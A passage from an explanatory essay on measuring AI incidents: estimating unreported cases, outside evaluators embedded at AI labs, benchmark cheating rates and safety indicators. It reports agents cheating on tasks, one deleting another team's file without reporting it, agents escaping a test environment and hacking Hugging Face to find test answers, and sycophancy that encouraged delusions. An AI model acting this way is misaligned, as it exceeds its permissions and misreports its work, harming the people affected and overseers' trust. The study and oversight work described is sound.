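The estimate has doubled from 100 to 200, although no incident has been added to either list. The 180 is unreliable because it depends on only two matches, but it shows why a company should estimate each severity grade separately where it has enough data.

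The estimate can also be too high. A user who gets a quick, helpful reply from the company may not complain in public, which makes the overlap too small. Missed matches have the same effect. If a newspaper writes only that "a chatbot" gave the advice, nobody may realise that the case is already on the company's list. With 6 matches instead of 10, the estimate rises to 167.

For chatbots, the first error is probably the larger one. Some victims never learn that the advice was wrong, so their cases have almost no chance of appearing on either list. It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

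A company could also reduce the estimated number of missing incidents to zero by copying the outside list into its own. Its list would grow to 55, all 25 outside incidents would match, and the estimated total would be 55 × 25 ÷ 25 = 55, with none missing. To prevent this, the company should give an outsider a dated copy of its list before anyone compares the two lists.

Outside lists of AI incidents are becoming easier to find, though they need a lot of cleaning. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports and rated about 41% as causing no real damage and 3.4% as severe. A company that makes a programming agent could pick out the reports about its own product and check them against its tracker. The list would be much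 less useful for medical advice products, because patients rarely report problems on GitHub.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with enough access could keep the dated list, draw the random sample and check the release log. In autumn 2026 two AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, though for other purposes.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic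 can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's first redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. But METR could freely publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

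METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

Incident figures should be easier to publish under these terms than research secrets. A rate of two medical incidents per million health conversations doesn't help a competitor build a model. The usage figures behind it may be commercially sensitive, but METR could check them privately and publish only the rate.

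OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
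- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It will also test monitoring, under a preliminary agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
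- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish claims based on what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

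The rule about employees would matter a great deal for incident counts, because an employee's memory may be the only evidence of an incident if a manager has discouraged reports. Apollo could then tell the public that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but perhaps not what it was.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. That criticism seems fair, since OpenAI limits what each assessor can examine. Still, METR's task includes looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. If METR searches without first seeing what the monitors flagged, the two sets of findings could be compared by capture-recapture.

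None of these assessments is designed to count harm to the public. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it concerned agents that the companies used internally. The visits are also temporary. A team that stays for four months can check whether a company keeps honest records, but the company will keep making releases after the team leaves.

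### Cheating rates in tests

Outsiders can test a model without entering the company. In early December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks. The firm publishes every result but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

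| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. It notes that most public safety data come from developers' own tests, so an independent comparison is valuable. The differences are also large enough to matter to a company choosing an agent.

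These test results aren't incident rates, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent could cheat, and ordinary work may offer such opportunities less often. Some models are also used more than others. Suppose one task in 1,000 offers a similar opportunity, and agents cheat on those tasks as often as in the tests. If GPT-6.2 Astra did 100 million tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash did one million, Astra would cheat about 800 times and Flash about 630 times, even though Astra had the best test result.

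A company should publish test results and incidents separately. Tests can reveal a dangerous tendency before anyone gets hurt, and they put every model through the same scenarios. Incidents show what happened with real users, in situations nobody thought to test. If a model does well in tests but its incident rate rises, the tests may be missing something, or staff may have become better at noticing harm.

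Companies should also include internal use in their incident and exposure figures, because otherwise a serious incident before launch won't be attributed to any release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

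### Safety performance indicators

Unlike the measures so far, which count events, safety performance indicators start with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Each indicator tests one claim in that argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, recommends these indicators.

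A safety case for the medical chatbot might include these claims.

| Claim | Indicator | When the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt edit passes review before it goes live | Unreviewed prompts running in production | There is one |
| Staff detect harmful prompt edits within 24 hours | Time to detection | One takes longer |
| Fewer than one health conversation in 100,000 contains advice to stop prescribed medication without seeing a doctor | Rate in a random sample | The rate is clearly higher |

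The first claim would have failed at xAI in May 2025 as soon as the unauthorised edit went live, even if Grok had never mentioned South Africa. The edit would not have counted towards change failure rate until somebody saw the posts and intervened. The third claim can fail without any release, for example if users start asking different questions.

DORA metrics don't show whether a system is safe enough for a particular use. A change failure rate of 5% may be better than 10%, but a company can't tell from either figure whether its chatbot is safe enough to give medical advice. An indicator tied to a safety claim requires the company to decide in advance what result would prove the claim wrong. If the claim fails, the company can see which part of the system needs attention.

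Companies usually write a safety case before launching a product, but an AI company may change the product many times a week afterwards. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, proposes software that links each claim to its indicators and helps developers revise the argument as the system changes. They demonstrated it on a template for a safety case about hacking abilities. The demonstration shows how the method would work, but it doesn't test whether a company with dozens of releases a month could keep its safety case up to date.

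The work could be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that the rate in the third claim is below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 health conversations without finding a single case. An automatic grader could read them faster, but the company would then need evidence that the grader rarely misses such advice.

Companies can also game the claims. If the second claim allowed a month for detection, the medication example, which took ten days to detect, would pass. A manager responsible for keeping every indicator within its limit has the same reason to hide an incident as one with a target for incident counts. When a claim fails, the company should correct the system or the argument rather than cut a manager's bonus.

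Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. Apollo is taking this approach in its project at OpenAI, where it will assess claims including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove that claim. Outside evaluators can also object that a claim is too weak, which employees may find harder to do.

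Indicators can't cover a danger that the safety case leaves out. Before April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it would probably have made no claim about sycophancy in a safety case either. Every indicator could then have stayed within its limit while ChatGPT encouraged people's delusions. A company therefore still needs to count incidents of every kind, including those that don't contradict any of its claims.
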